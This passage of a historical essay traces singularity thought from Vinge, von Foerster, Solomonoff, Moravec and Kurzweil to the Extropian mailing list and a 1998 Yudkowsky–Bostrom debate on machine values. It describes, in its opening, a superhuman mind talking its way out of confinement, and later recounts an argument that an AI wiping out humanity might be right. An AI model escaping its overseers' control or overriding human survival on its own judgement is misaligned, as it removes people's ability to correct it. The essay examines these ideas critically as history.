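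Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, had proposed in 1986 that people could keep superhuman machines physically confined or bound by rules, and use their results safely. Vinge doubted that confinement would work. He asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters, and the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge called a mind that was only faster than a human's "weak superhumanity", and thought the stronger kind would be far stranger. A dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never reach a human insight, and human minds might be just as limited compared with a strongly superhuman one.

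He rejected built-in rules because he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. This is the same as the argument against a ban, and it fails if safe machines turn out to be about as useful as dangerous ones or if someone can enforce the rules on everybody.

### Worse than extinction

These arguments are the basis of Vinge's complaint that Good had not pursued the "most disturbing consequences" of his idea. Good hoped for a docile machine, but Vinge answered that the machine Good described would be no more our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The complaint is a little unfair, since Good had mentioned that the human race might become redundant. Vinge may not have known the whole paper well in 1993. When he read it closely for his 2003 notes, he found it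 "even more insightful" than the passage he had quoted.

Vinge wrote that the post-human era could be "pretty bad". The human race might become physically extinct, and he suggested that this might not be the scariest possibility. Larger minds, he thought, would still have uses for minds of human ability, as parts of machines or of themselves. These lesser minds might be the closest thing left to humanity, and some might be very like people, but with a single-minded dedication that would put a person of our time in a mental hospital.

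Vinge's alternative was intelligence amplification, using computers to make people cleverer instead of building a separate mind. He thought this was very likely easier, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing the human brain. He suggested teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, programs that take guidance from their users as well as giving it, better tools for artists, and more use of the internet as a combined human and machine system.

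Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was also safer, but admitted that he couldn't. Amplifying a few individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and millions of years of evolution have shaped human brains for deadly competition. A machine designed from scratch might be kinder. So although he preferred amplification, he did not recommend it as the safer option.

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, contrasted a soft takeoff, in which reaching superhuman intelligence takes years, with a hard takeoff that could be over in less than 100 hours. He was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one. He thought amplifying human intelligence might let people keep up with events and have some control over them. He wanted this research done in public and its benefits spread widely, because he thought nobody could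 ban secret military work on it.

### Alarm or invitation

Vinge gave no single answer in 1993 about the outcome he expected. In his best case, humans would become their own successors and could live as long as the universe allows, but even that troubled him. He thought a mind that never grew would end up repeating itself like a tape loop, while one that grew without limit would eventually have little in common with the person it used to be. He concluded that the new era was "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil".

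Vinge was just as divided about his own wishes. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired*, Kelly (1995) asked about his dream in life. Vinge said it was "to be a whole lot smarter and live forever", and added that this might sound a lot like hell. He compared a person who keeps growing to a thimble of dye poured into larger and larger bodies of water, and finally into the Atlantic.

Vinge thought competition made the singularity inevitable if it was possible at all, but that people had some influence over its form. He compared them to someone setting off an avalanche, who can choose where to push but may not know which push is right. By 2003 he thought the value of planning might depend on the speed of the takeoff. He thought the most nightmarish case was a race between two states, with decades' worth of espionage packed into the last few hours.

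Vinge asked his readers to work on projects that would "advance us toward the Singularity" by amplifying human intelligence, and he asked nobody to stop. A frightened reader could fairly take the paper as an alarm, since Vinge announces in the abstract that the human era will end and asks whether we can survive. An ambitious programmer could just as fairly take it as an invitation, with a list of things to work on and immortality as a possible reward. Because Vinge thought that stopping was impossible, even readers who shared his fear had a reason to take part.

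The version in the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review* reached a more general audience. Its guest editor, Stewart Brand, had asked Vinge for an article because the idea had haunted him since he read *Marooned in Realtime*. For *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), Vinge dropped the abstract and the subtitle, "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era". Magazine readers therefore didn't reach the discussion of extinction until several pages in, though Brand had already expressed some unease in his introduction.

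Vinge's other cuts removed both warnings and hopes. He cut a remark that superhuman machines would threaten the human status quo, and another that an internet that woke up could be a nightmare. But he also cut his most hopeful picture of controlled machines, in which a willing slave with a thousand times our abilities grants every safe wish and the universe fills with "benevolent gods". He dropped Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you, but restored it in his 2003 notes. In the NASA text he had admitted to "rampant technological optimism", and in the magazine he dropped the word "rampant". The article is less dramatic than the paper, but it isn't clearly more optimistic or more pessimistic.

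### Who was listening

The essays are good evidence of what a scientifically trained writer could say in public, and to whom. Vinge described the singularity to AI researchers in 1982, to *Omni* readers in 1983, and to aerospace specialists in 1993. By then, a serious meeting could include a paper that discussed human extinction and immortality as practical possibilities.

Quotations in the Historical Dictionary show some of the ways the word spread. In 1989 the writer Marc Stiegler described the singularity as a time when change becomes too fast for people to keep up with. He credited Vinge but left out the superhuman minds that Vinge considered essential. In 1994 a contributor to *Science Fiction Eye* made fun of enthusiasts as victims of an illness who dismissed microelectronics as boring because it was doomed. A speaker in a 1996 novel by Ken MacLeod promises that people will one day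 control the singularity as they learned to control fire. Dictionary volunteers collected these quotations as examples of usage, so they are poor evidence of what readers believed and don't show how many were afraid. Fuller records survive of how the Extropians received Vinge.

### If it doesn't happen

Vinge also took seriously the possibility that the singularity would not happen. In February 2007 he gave a talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. He described an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody learns to write software that makes good use of powerful hardware. He imagined elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around old people's homes, asking where the singularity is. In this scenario, large projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Demand for faster chips then falls, and manufacturers slow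 down until progress stops, even though no physical limit has been reached.

Vinge sketched three futures that might follow. In one, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War returns and may end in a war that destroys civilisation. In another, population gently declines, everybody becomes prosperous, and a golden age lasts for thousands of years. In the third, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found this last future much more plausible than the golden age, and recommended self-supporting settlements in space as the best hope of long-term survival.

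A future without superhuman machines was therefore not necessarily safe. In 1983 Vinge had treated nuclear war as a device for keeping the future intelligible, but by 2007 he saw it as one of the main dangers of a future without a singularity. He called the singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic outcome", which is weaker than calling it likely, because a catastrophe might be likelier. Brand, summarizing the talk in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, reported that Vinge thought it the most likely outcome, without the qualification. Vinge may have put it that way aloud, but the summary makes him seem more confident than his notes do.

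### The forecast in late 2026

Vinge stood by his dates in 2003 and again in a talk to AI researchers (Vinge, 2010), where he said that hardware still seemed to be following Moravec's curve. He died in March 2024, six years before the end of the range he had predicted.

In the 2010 talk, Vinge described the singularity as the arrival of creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". By late 2026, AI has met that standard in some fields but not all. It is strongest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and weaker in open-ended work such as judging which research is worth doing. By that definition, Altman and Musk were too early when they declared in July that the singularity had arrived.

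Vinge's forecast is still unresolved, but it looks much better than Good's, which put the arrival of an ultraintelligent machine in about 1993 or 1994. The Age of Failed Dreams now looks unlikely, since AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, much as Minsky expected. Vinge seems to have been wrong that joining people to computers would be an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI. The systems nearest to his standard are AI programs, and people have not become superhuman by the other route.

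## Growth curves as evidence, from von Foerster to Kurzweil

Vinge based his dates largely on the curve of rising computing power. Other writers relied on curves much more heavily, and some published equations. The best-known equation has the human population reaching infinity in November 2026. Three engineers published it in 1960 as a warning.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double, while one that grows hyperbolically doubles faster as it gets larger. Suppose two towns start with 1,000 people each and both double in the first fifty years. The exponential town doubles again in the next fifty and has 4,000 people after a century. The hyperbolic town doubles again in twenty-five years, then again in twelve and a half. It has 10,000 people after ninety years and 100,000 after ninety-nine. Its population after t years is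 100,000 / (100 − t), which is undefined at a hundred years because the denominator is zero.

Growth per person is constant in the exponential town but proportional to the population in the hyperbolic town, so the hyperbolic town's total growth is proportional to the square of its population. Only the hyperbolic curve has a mathematical singularity, because it reaches infinity in a finite time. An exponential curve eventually passes every size but is never infinite. The two curves can be hard to tell apart early on. After twenty-five years the towns' populations differ by about 6 per cent, a gap that rough historical estimates could easily hide.

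### A doomsday for population

Crowding usually slows the growth of an animal population, because the animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that people might be different because they communicate. People can form coalitions against nature, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive, and growth per person would then rise with numbers. They tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that this formula fitted best:

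N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the world's population and t is the year. Since the exponent is almost 1, the population roughly doubles whenever half the remaining time has passed. The typical error was about 7 per cent.

The fraction .87 falls in mid-November, but the margin of error on the date was five and a half years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Another joke in the paper is that the formula, when run backwards, puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, more than eight times the age that astronomers then gave the universe.

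The paper had a serious purpose, though. In the population debate at the time, optimists trusted technology to feed everyone, and pessimists expected hunger. Von Foerster and his colleagues agreed with the optimists about food, because population had kept to the curve through several technological revolutions. But they concluded that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. To prevent this, they wanted a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold the population steady. It would have to cut the birth rate by about half and the average family to just over two children.

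The paper gave a conditional warning and made a request. Within weeks, the magazine Science News dropped the condition and ran the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who had wanted people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did. Rocha thinks the paper makes clear that von Foerster never believed in the date.

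The formula's later record looks like this, with United Nations estimates for comparison:

| Year | Formula | UN estimate | Yearly growth under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14.4% |

The formula predicted total population well for more than thirty years. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, noted that in 1994, halfway to the date, the population was ahead of the curve. But the growth rate had diverged from the formula long before then. Real growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, faster than the formula's 1.5 per cent for 1960, and then declined. The formula's rate kept climbing, and by 1994 it was about twice the real one. Because the early lead hid the later slowdown, anyone who checked only the total in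 1990 would have thought the law still held, two decades after the growth rate had stopped rising as the law required.

Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. According to Shendruk's *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026), the world's birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, about the cut called for in von Foerster's paper. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis suggesting that humanity is now probably having too few children to replace itself. On November 13, 2026, there were around 8.3 billion people, according to DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The paper itself probably had little to do with the fall in births, since population growth was already peaking when it came out.

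Von Foerster's loop depended on people turning better technology into more people, and they stopped doing so. A loop made of machines might not stop this way, because an owner who can afford twice as many computers may well buy them.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff put computers into the loop in 1985. He had attended the 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name, and he invented algorithmic probability, a mathematical theory of prediction, as Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, recounts. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), he reasoned as follows:

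1. Human computer scientists halve the price of computing about every four years.
2. Once machines can do computer science as well as people, someone builds enough of them to equal the whole human community. With twice as many researchers, the price halves in two years.
3. The same yearly budget now buys more machine researchers, who bring the price down faster still.

If each halving took half as long as the one before, endless halvings would fit into eight years, as in the "speed explosion" that Chalmers later described. Solomonoff's own equations are a little more careful. Let c be the size of the research community, with the human one counted as 1, x the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending:

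dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Money buys researchers at the current price, and the price falls at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Together these give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R, which contains the same squared term as the equation for the hyperbolic town. For any positive amount of spending, c becomes infinite at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". If R is 1, enough to buy the equivalent of the human community in a year at the starting price, this takes about 4.6 years. With a tenth of the money it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5, only about seventeen years longer than with the full budget.

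Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand brains' worth, his figure for the whole community, would have cost $100 billion then but only $100 million by 2025. With spending of $10 million a year from that point, the infinity point would come in about 2036. This calculation covered only hardware, and he thought the general theory of problem solving the machines would also need might take one to fifty years.

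He knew that an infinity usually means the equations no longer describe the world, and he expected growth of at least a hundredfold instead. He also identified his main assumption, that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. He admitted that for technologies not yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past."

This is a strong assumption, because twice as many researchers must always halve the time, however hard the remaining problems are. Later disputes about returns to AI research concern the same point. Every step could be faster than the last without progress ever reaching an infinity point. If the steps took 4 years, then 2, then 1⅓, then 1, then ⅘, and so on, the total time would grow without limit.

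Solomonoff worried mainly that people would be unable to absorb what the machines discovered, and little about the machines disobeying. The previous hundred years had produced relativity, aircraft, quantum mechanics, fusion bombs and computers, and he asked his readers to imagine all of it arriving in a single year. People had already had decades to decide what to do with nuclear energy, and in his view they had spent enormous sums and gained little from it, not even security.

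He hoped that the machines could help by explaining each new technology, and he thought people would be foolish to use one that nobody could understand. The machines might also predict the results of social policies, but he saw that publishing a prediction can make it come true. Two different forecasts might each prove correct if published, one leading to many people being hurt and the other to none, so somebody would have to choose between them on ethical grounds. He doubted that people would necessarily use even good predictions wisely. He ended by saying that the future would be "far more exciting than the wildest eras of the past".

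### Moravec's estimate, and why he would build anyway

The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose estimate Vinge had relied on, tried to measure how much computing a brain does. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he compared the retina, the best understood large circuit in the nervous system, with robot vision programs that detect edges and motion. He judged that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to match the retina. He scaled this up to ten trillion (10¹³) calculations a second for the whole brain. If costs kept falling, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

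*Robot Predictions Evolution* explains that Moravec later raised the estimate to a hundred trillion because he now compared the brain and the retina by volume, and brain neurons tend to be much larger than those in the retina. His date for the $1,000 machine stayed at about 2030, since the cost of computing had fallen faster than he expected. A tenfold error about the brain matters little on an exponential curve, because fewer than four doublings make up for it, but an error about the doubling time matters far more because it applies to every doubling. A machine with enough power also needs the right program.

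Moravec argued that his machines would threaten human existence, however benevolent they were, because they could live in the same ecological niche as humans and do better there. But he thought people had little choice about building them. A country that gave up automation would lose to richer or better armed rivals. If the whole human race gave it up, a plague, an asteroid or some other accident would eventually kill everyone.

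This resembles Good's claim that survival depends on an ultraintelligent machine, though Good was probably thinking of a nuclear war in the next few decades and Moravec of accidents that might be millions of years away. Such distant dangers give little reason to hurry. The urgency came from the competition between countries, which would apply even if the machines were certain to replace us. Moravec was fairly content with that prospect, since he thought of the machines as humanity's children and was willing to let them inherit.

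### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of a machine that reads print aloud, made the curve famous. His 1999 bestseller, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, revived a long-dormant debate about machine intelligence, according to *Kurzweil's law* (2001). He made the argument most compactly in a long essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), and expanded it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

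Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that each stage of evolution produces better tools for the next, so progress speeds up, first in living things and then in technology. His main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many instructions per second $1,000 bought after inflation. The vertical axis was logarithmic, so steady exponential growth would have appeared as a straight line, but the line bent upwards. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

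Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying a hundred billion neurons by a thousand connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. This is two thousand times Moravec's first figure, a gap that computers would close in eleven years if their power doubled annually. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one human brain in about 2023 and of the whole human race in about 2049. By 2005 he had moved the first date to around 2020, according to a review on the website Fourmilab.

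Kurzweil's two best-known dates are 2029, when he predicts an AI will be able to do everything any human can, and 2045, when he predicts the singularity. The critical book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim that by 2045 we will have multiplied our intelligence "a billion fold by merging with the intelligence we have created".

Kurzweil's curve comes close to being hyperbolic but isn't. Leaving out the constants, his simplest model assumes that computing power V rises in step with W, our knowledge of how to build computers, so V = W. Computers add to that knowledge in proportion to their power, so dW/dt = V. The result is ordinary exponential growth. He then added exponentially growing spending, which makes the growth rate itself rise, but computing power still stays finite at every date.

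He called the first assumption conservative because "innovation is multiplicative, not additive," as he wrote for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004). Taken literally, this means that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power by a constant factor, so V = eᵂ. The solution is then V = 1/(T − t), a hyperbola like von Foerster's, which reaches infinity at date T. A small change in one assumption determines whether the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, and a century of noisy data on computer prices can hardly settle which version is right.

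### The merger and the dangers

Kurzweil used the curve in *Reinventing Humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006) to promise that hunger, poverty and pollution would end, that illness as we know it would be eradicated, and that people would live as long as they chose.

These hopes depend less on the growth curve than on people merging with machines. Vinge had feared that people would be to superhuman machines what rabbits are to us. Kurzweil expected no such divide, because people would join their brains to the machines and become the superhuman minds themselves. Anyone who stayed purely biological would find these minds to be "transcendent servants", able to satisfy human wishes with a trivial part of their power. He expected such devotion because the new minds would derive from human design and revere their biological origins. That is a weak reason to expect it, and charts of computer prices don't support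 it.

Kurzweil discussed dangers more than his reputation suggests. In the 2001 essay he wrote that progress will "literally get out of our control" and that we will lose the illusion of having a hand "on the plug". The essay is partly a reply to Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who had argued in *Wired* in 2000 that people should give up research into the most dangerous technologies. Event organisers liked to pair the two men as optimist and pessimist. Kurzweil rejected Joy's remedy, but said he usually ended up defending Joy against people who thought these technologies were impossible. When a Nobel laureate told them that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil answered that progress was accelerating, so a hundred years of it at the current rate would take only twenty-five.

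*The Singularity Is Near* has a chapter on engineered viruses, runaway nanomachines and hostile AI. Kurzweil thought that defensive technology could deal with the first two, but conceded that no purely technical defence would work against an AI more intelligent than its makers. He accepted some narrow limits on research but opposed giving up whole fields, because he thought this would require a totalitarian government and drive the work underground. His main suggestion for AI was that society should practise the values it wanted the machines to inherit, which is a weak response to a danger he thought technology alone could not solve.

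### Complaints about the curve

Kurzweil's list of milestones, which runs from the first cells through the wheel to the World Wide Web at ever shorter intervals, was easy to criticize. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. Anyone who names one great event from about a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, one from ten million and so on will find that history speeds up toward a climax on the day they make the list. An encyclopaedia editor in 1900 could have used the same method to find a singularity in 1900. Kurzweil answered in 2005 by combining fifteen lists drawn up by other people. That removes the suspicion that he picked the events to suit his theory, but the other lists were also modern and shared the bias toward the recent past. The chart of computers is better evidence because it measures one quantity throughout.

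A more general objection is that growth eventually stops. A new technology typically follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. In *Singularity draft review*, the economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q (2005), observed that on current trends transistors would be smaller than atoms within about fifteen years. Kurzweil agreed that any single technology levels off, and expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019. But he argued that a new technology had taken over each time, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and that three-dimensional circuits would come next. In the comments under Quiggin's review, Tyler Emerson added that the physical limits are immensely far away. By one physicist's calculation, a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform about 10⁵⁰ calculations a second.

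Another commenter objected that many things go on for hundreds of years and then stop. World population followed von Foerster's curve for nearly two thousand years, but it left the curve long before people ran out of room, because their behaviour changed. A distant physical limit is therefore weak evidence that growth will continue until it reaches that limit.

An exponential curve has no singular point, and the place where it seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the axes. Kurzweil conceded this in 2001, writing that growth rates "remain finite" and that the break would exist only from our limited point of view. Von Foerster's date came from his equation, whereas Kurzweil chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created in that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. If he had chosen a million times instead, the date would have been several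 years earlier.

Quiggin's own objection was economic. If the price of computing halves and people buy two and a half times as much, they spend more on it than before, and computing becomes a larger part of the economy. If they buy only one and a half times as much, they spend less, and computing ends up very fast, nearly free and not very important. In the first case, he thought, the economy might grow much faster, perhaps by 70 per cent a year for a few years. He was unconvinced by Kurzweil, but thought even a small chance of such growth was worth planning for.

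### The forecasts in late 2026

Kurzweil has missed some forecasts badly. "By 2009, computers will disappear," he wrote in *Accelerating Intelligence*, because eyeglasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto our retinas. He later rated his forecasts 86 per cent accurate, but *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that outside graders gave him lower marks.

The hardware forecasts have done better, though Moravec's did better than Kurzweil's. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a $2,000 graphics card that does about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, a generous count because the arithmetic is very imprecise. That is 1.5 × 10¹⁵ per $1,000, less than a tenth of what Kurzweil expected by 2023 but well above the 10¹⁴ that Moravec expected by about 2030. Kurzweil's annual doubling seems to have been too fast. Three-dimensional carbon nanotube circuits, which he favoured as the successor to flat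 silicon, have not replaced it either.

Kurzweil's record on AI itself looks much better. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, published in 2024, he kept his predicted dates of 2029 and 2045. Most people found the 2029 date absurd in 2005, but some forecasters now consider it cautious. He also wrote in 2001 that computers would learn to read during the 2010s and could then absorb all the world's literature. Language models came about in roughly this way, a few years later than he predicted. But he thought the most promising way to get the software was to scan and copy the human brain, and nobody built the current systems that way.

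Quiggin reposted his old review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". Kurzweil's predicted date has stayed at 2045, although the joke implies that it keeps moving. Twenty years from 2026 is 2046, one year later. The post gives no new evidence that progress has slowed.

His economic question has held up better. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), posted on 29 November, he asked whether demand for computing would grow fast enough to pay for the new data centres. He found it slightly more plausible that AI would transform fields such as coding and mathematics and leave others largely unchanged, but added that "no one can tell for sure".

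People have not, however, merged their minds with machines in anything like the way Kurzweil imagined. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, he will have predicted the date correctly but been wrong about the merger that was supposed to make it good.

The responses to Kurzweil show that when people expect such machines to arrive has little to do with whether they welcome them. Joy accepted the same rapid progress but wanted people to give up the research. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson didn't believe in Kurzweil's exponentials but shared his ethics, and said he would salute witty and original machines if they ever made humans obsolete.

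## Records of the transhumanist movement, 1988 to 2013

The merger of people and machines that Kurzweil promised is an older idea than the computer. In 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal published *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, in which he imagined human brains living on in mechanical bodies and joining into larger minds. Anyone who refused might end up in a "human zoo", managed so well that the inhabitants would not notice. In a 1957 essay Julian Huxley, a biologist and the first head of UNESCO, used the word "transhumanism" for the belief that humanity could transcend itself. He expected this to come mostly from knowledge and better living conditions. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, traced the desire for new capacities back to the beginnings of our species. Transhumanists thus already hoped to become more than human when they heard of the intelligence explosion,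 and that hope had not depended on a machine that designs better machines.

### The Extropians

Max More, a philosophy graduate from Bristol who had moved to Los Angeles, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 with Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow. The title means the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. More and Bell founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, and a mailing list followed in 1991.

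The Observer (1995) reported that Max More had been the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American firm that freezes its clients after death. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) described the Extropians as a loose group of programmers, philosophy graduates and libertarians who celebrated "boundless growth" and thought it was time to forget "eco-panic". In *The Extropian Creed* (2000), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote that they wanted to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments in the process.

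More set out the group's beliefs in a list of principles that he kept revising. The first was "Boundless Expansion". In an August 1992 version that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, this meant seeking more intelligence, wisdom and "personal power", an unlimited lifespan, and the removal of natural, social and biological limits. In the version of *The Extropian Principles* that circulated on the mailing list in the mid-1990s, More had replaced "personal power" with the milder "effectiveness". A copy of version 2.5, *Principles Of Extropy*, adds expanding into the universe and "advancing without end".

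Version 2.5 also includes "Dynamic Optimism", which means fuelling action with positive expectations. A group that makes optimism a principle will produce optimistic documents whatever its members privately expect, so the optimism in them is weak evidence that members had considered the dangers and found them small. Max More later toned down the language. In September 1998, in *Extropian Principles 3.0* (More, 1998), he asked the list to criticize a new draft with seven principles instead of five. In the finished version, boundless expansion became "Perpetual Progress", and the optimism became "practical".

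The promise in the Extropian principles is that people will become more intelligent and live longer. These goals would be worth pursuing even if no machine ever designed a better machine, and people could share them without believing in the singularity. In 1991 Mark Potts, an Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus, coined the word "Singularitarian" for someone who believes in the singularity. Probably not all Extropians did, since otherwise they would have had little need for the word.

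The economist Robin Hanson, a regular contributor, collected critical comments on Vinge's idea for the magazine's online edition in 1998. The collection is the best record of how the Extropians received the idea, and many of them had doubts. More had founded the Extropians, perhaps the most optimistic group in this history, but he doubted that there would be an explosion at all. He argued that a few very fast machines would still depend on people to get things done, so the economy would slow them down. Bostrom, then a young philosopher in London, questioned whether the future beyond the singularity was unpredictable. The discussion was more about how sudden and how predictable the change would be than about whether it would be good.

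Most of what follows comes from the Extropians' mailing list, which is an uneven source. Members treated many of the early posts as private, and the public archive seems to begin in mid-1996. That leaves a gap of about five years, including the months after Vinge's 1993 essay, when the first reactions would have appeared. The list also overrepresents people who liked to argue, since members who posted several times a day left thousands of messages, and it has no record of subscribers who read everything and worried in silence. The archive can therefore show that somebody held a view on a certain date, but not how many members shared it.

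### "As fast as possible"

Eliezer Yudkowsky posted often. In November 1996, at seventeen, he announced his essay *Staring into the Singularity* to the list. Yudkowsky (1996) said the essay would make clear how incomprehensible minds smarter than ours would be, and explain why it was futile to discuss life after the singularity. It also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the singularity "as fast as possible". A later revision, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001), opens with the question of what happens if computing speeds double every two years and AIs do the research, which is the reasoning behind Chalmers's speed explosion.

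If nobody can know anything about life after the singularity, it is odd to be in a hurry to get there. Yudkowsky had an extra premise. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (Yudkowsky, 2008), one of a series of blog posts about his early mistakes, he recalled believing that superintelligence would necessarily bring "supermorality". Another post in the series, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008), reconstructs the argument he had built on this by 1997:

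1. Either life has a meaning or it doesn't.
2. If it doesn't, all outcomes are equally good, so nothing anyone does matters and the case can be ignored.
3. If it does, philosophers have failed to find the meaning in 2,500 years, and a superintelligence could find it.
4. Building a superintelligence is therefore the right thing to do, if anything is.

He also answered the objection that the machine might wipe out humanity. He argued that either this would be the right thing to do, or there was no right thing to do and therefore no reason to object.

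The argument leaves out a third case, in which there is a right thing to do and the machine does something else. The machine might work out what is right and not care, as a burglar may know that burglary is wrong. In 2008 Yudkowsky explained that he had thought of "should" as a force that would move any mind that understood it. That assumption made the third case look impossible, and he didn't notice he was making it.

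Posts from the time confirm the outline, and they are darker than one would expect from an enthusiast. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, admitted that "large chunks" of his 1996 essay were wrong. He was still sure that the "Powers", Vinge's word for superhuman minds, would be ethical, but he no longer thought ethics would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms, since efficiency might require it. He was willing to accept a painful death for himself, for those he loved and for the human race. He asked whether it was so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater", and said his dedication hardly depended on the odds.

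Another member, den Otter, replied that they shouldn't rely on surviving. He wanted transhumanists to get rich, set up a laboratory and create superintelligence by gradually upgrading people, with no separate AI. Yudkowsky (1998) answered that this was too slow, because each round of improving human brains would take at least a decade and the world might not last that long. He expected either a singularity or death in a nuclear war or a "nanowar", a war fought with molecular machines. He also trusted humans even less than AIs, and thought the first upgraded humans would build an AI anyway.

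In 1998 Yudkowsky already thought that superintelligence might kill everyone. Someone looking only for mentions of extinction would count him among the alarmed, although he was asking people to build it quickly. He did so despite the risk because he trusted the machine's judgement and believed that if it killed people, it would have a good reason.

### An argument in December 1998

Three months later, Bostrom challenged that trust on the same list. In the exchange that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted and answered on 6 December, Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent people are also very wicked. He accepted that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but said that whether it would be motivated to act on this was "a different question". He therefore argued that people should build strong moral drives into a superintelligence and make it place great value on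 human survival.

Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer", for reasons that are better than his conclusion. He asked Bostrom to define "human", and imagined that under too rigid a definition, a machine ordered to preserve humans might keep them alive for ever, forbid them to change, and leave them screaming with boredom. He argued that any error in the first set of values would either cancel out or grow as the machine improved itself, and that nobody could tell where a growing error would lead. He thought it was safer to program the machine to look for correct answers than to give it a particular set. He saw a 1 per cent chance that built-in rules could bring about a paradise where the alternative was extermination. Because people were going to enhance their own minds too, they would need the same rules, and he thought that made success a hundred times less likely, or one chance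 in ten thousand.

Bostrom (1998) replied the next day. He wrote that a superintelligence would understand what people meant by their moral terms, so a clumsy definition need not be fatal, and that a clause could let humans overrule the other laws by democratic vote. If the designers still got it wrong, he wrote, "then possibly we're fucked." Yudkowsky had compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that could run people over but that nobody could stop. Bostrom wanted to climb on early and get into the driver's seat. He also gave two reasons to protect humans that didn't depend on any theory of morality. People want to survive, which he considered reason enough to make sure they do. Protecting them would also insure against the terrible mistake of letting a machine destroy human life if it turned out to have great moral value after all.

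Bostrom and Yudkowsky each saw a problem that the other underrated. Bostrom saw that a machine could know what is good without wanting it. Yudkowsky saw how hard it is to write down human values, and how a small error might grow. But his own remedy doesn't avoid the difficulty, because somebody would still have to specify the goal "look for correct answers", and a machine that found the answers would still need a reason to act on them. Bostrom believed that the machine would understand us, but that would not solve the motivation problem he had raised. Together, the two problems make a much more worrying case than either man made in 1998, and much of the later warning is based on them.

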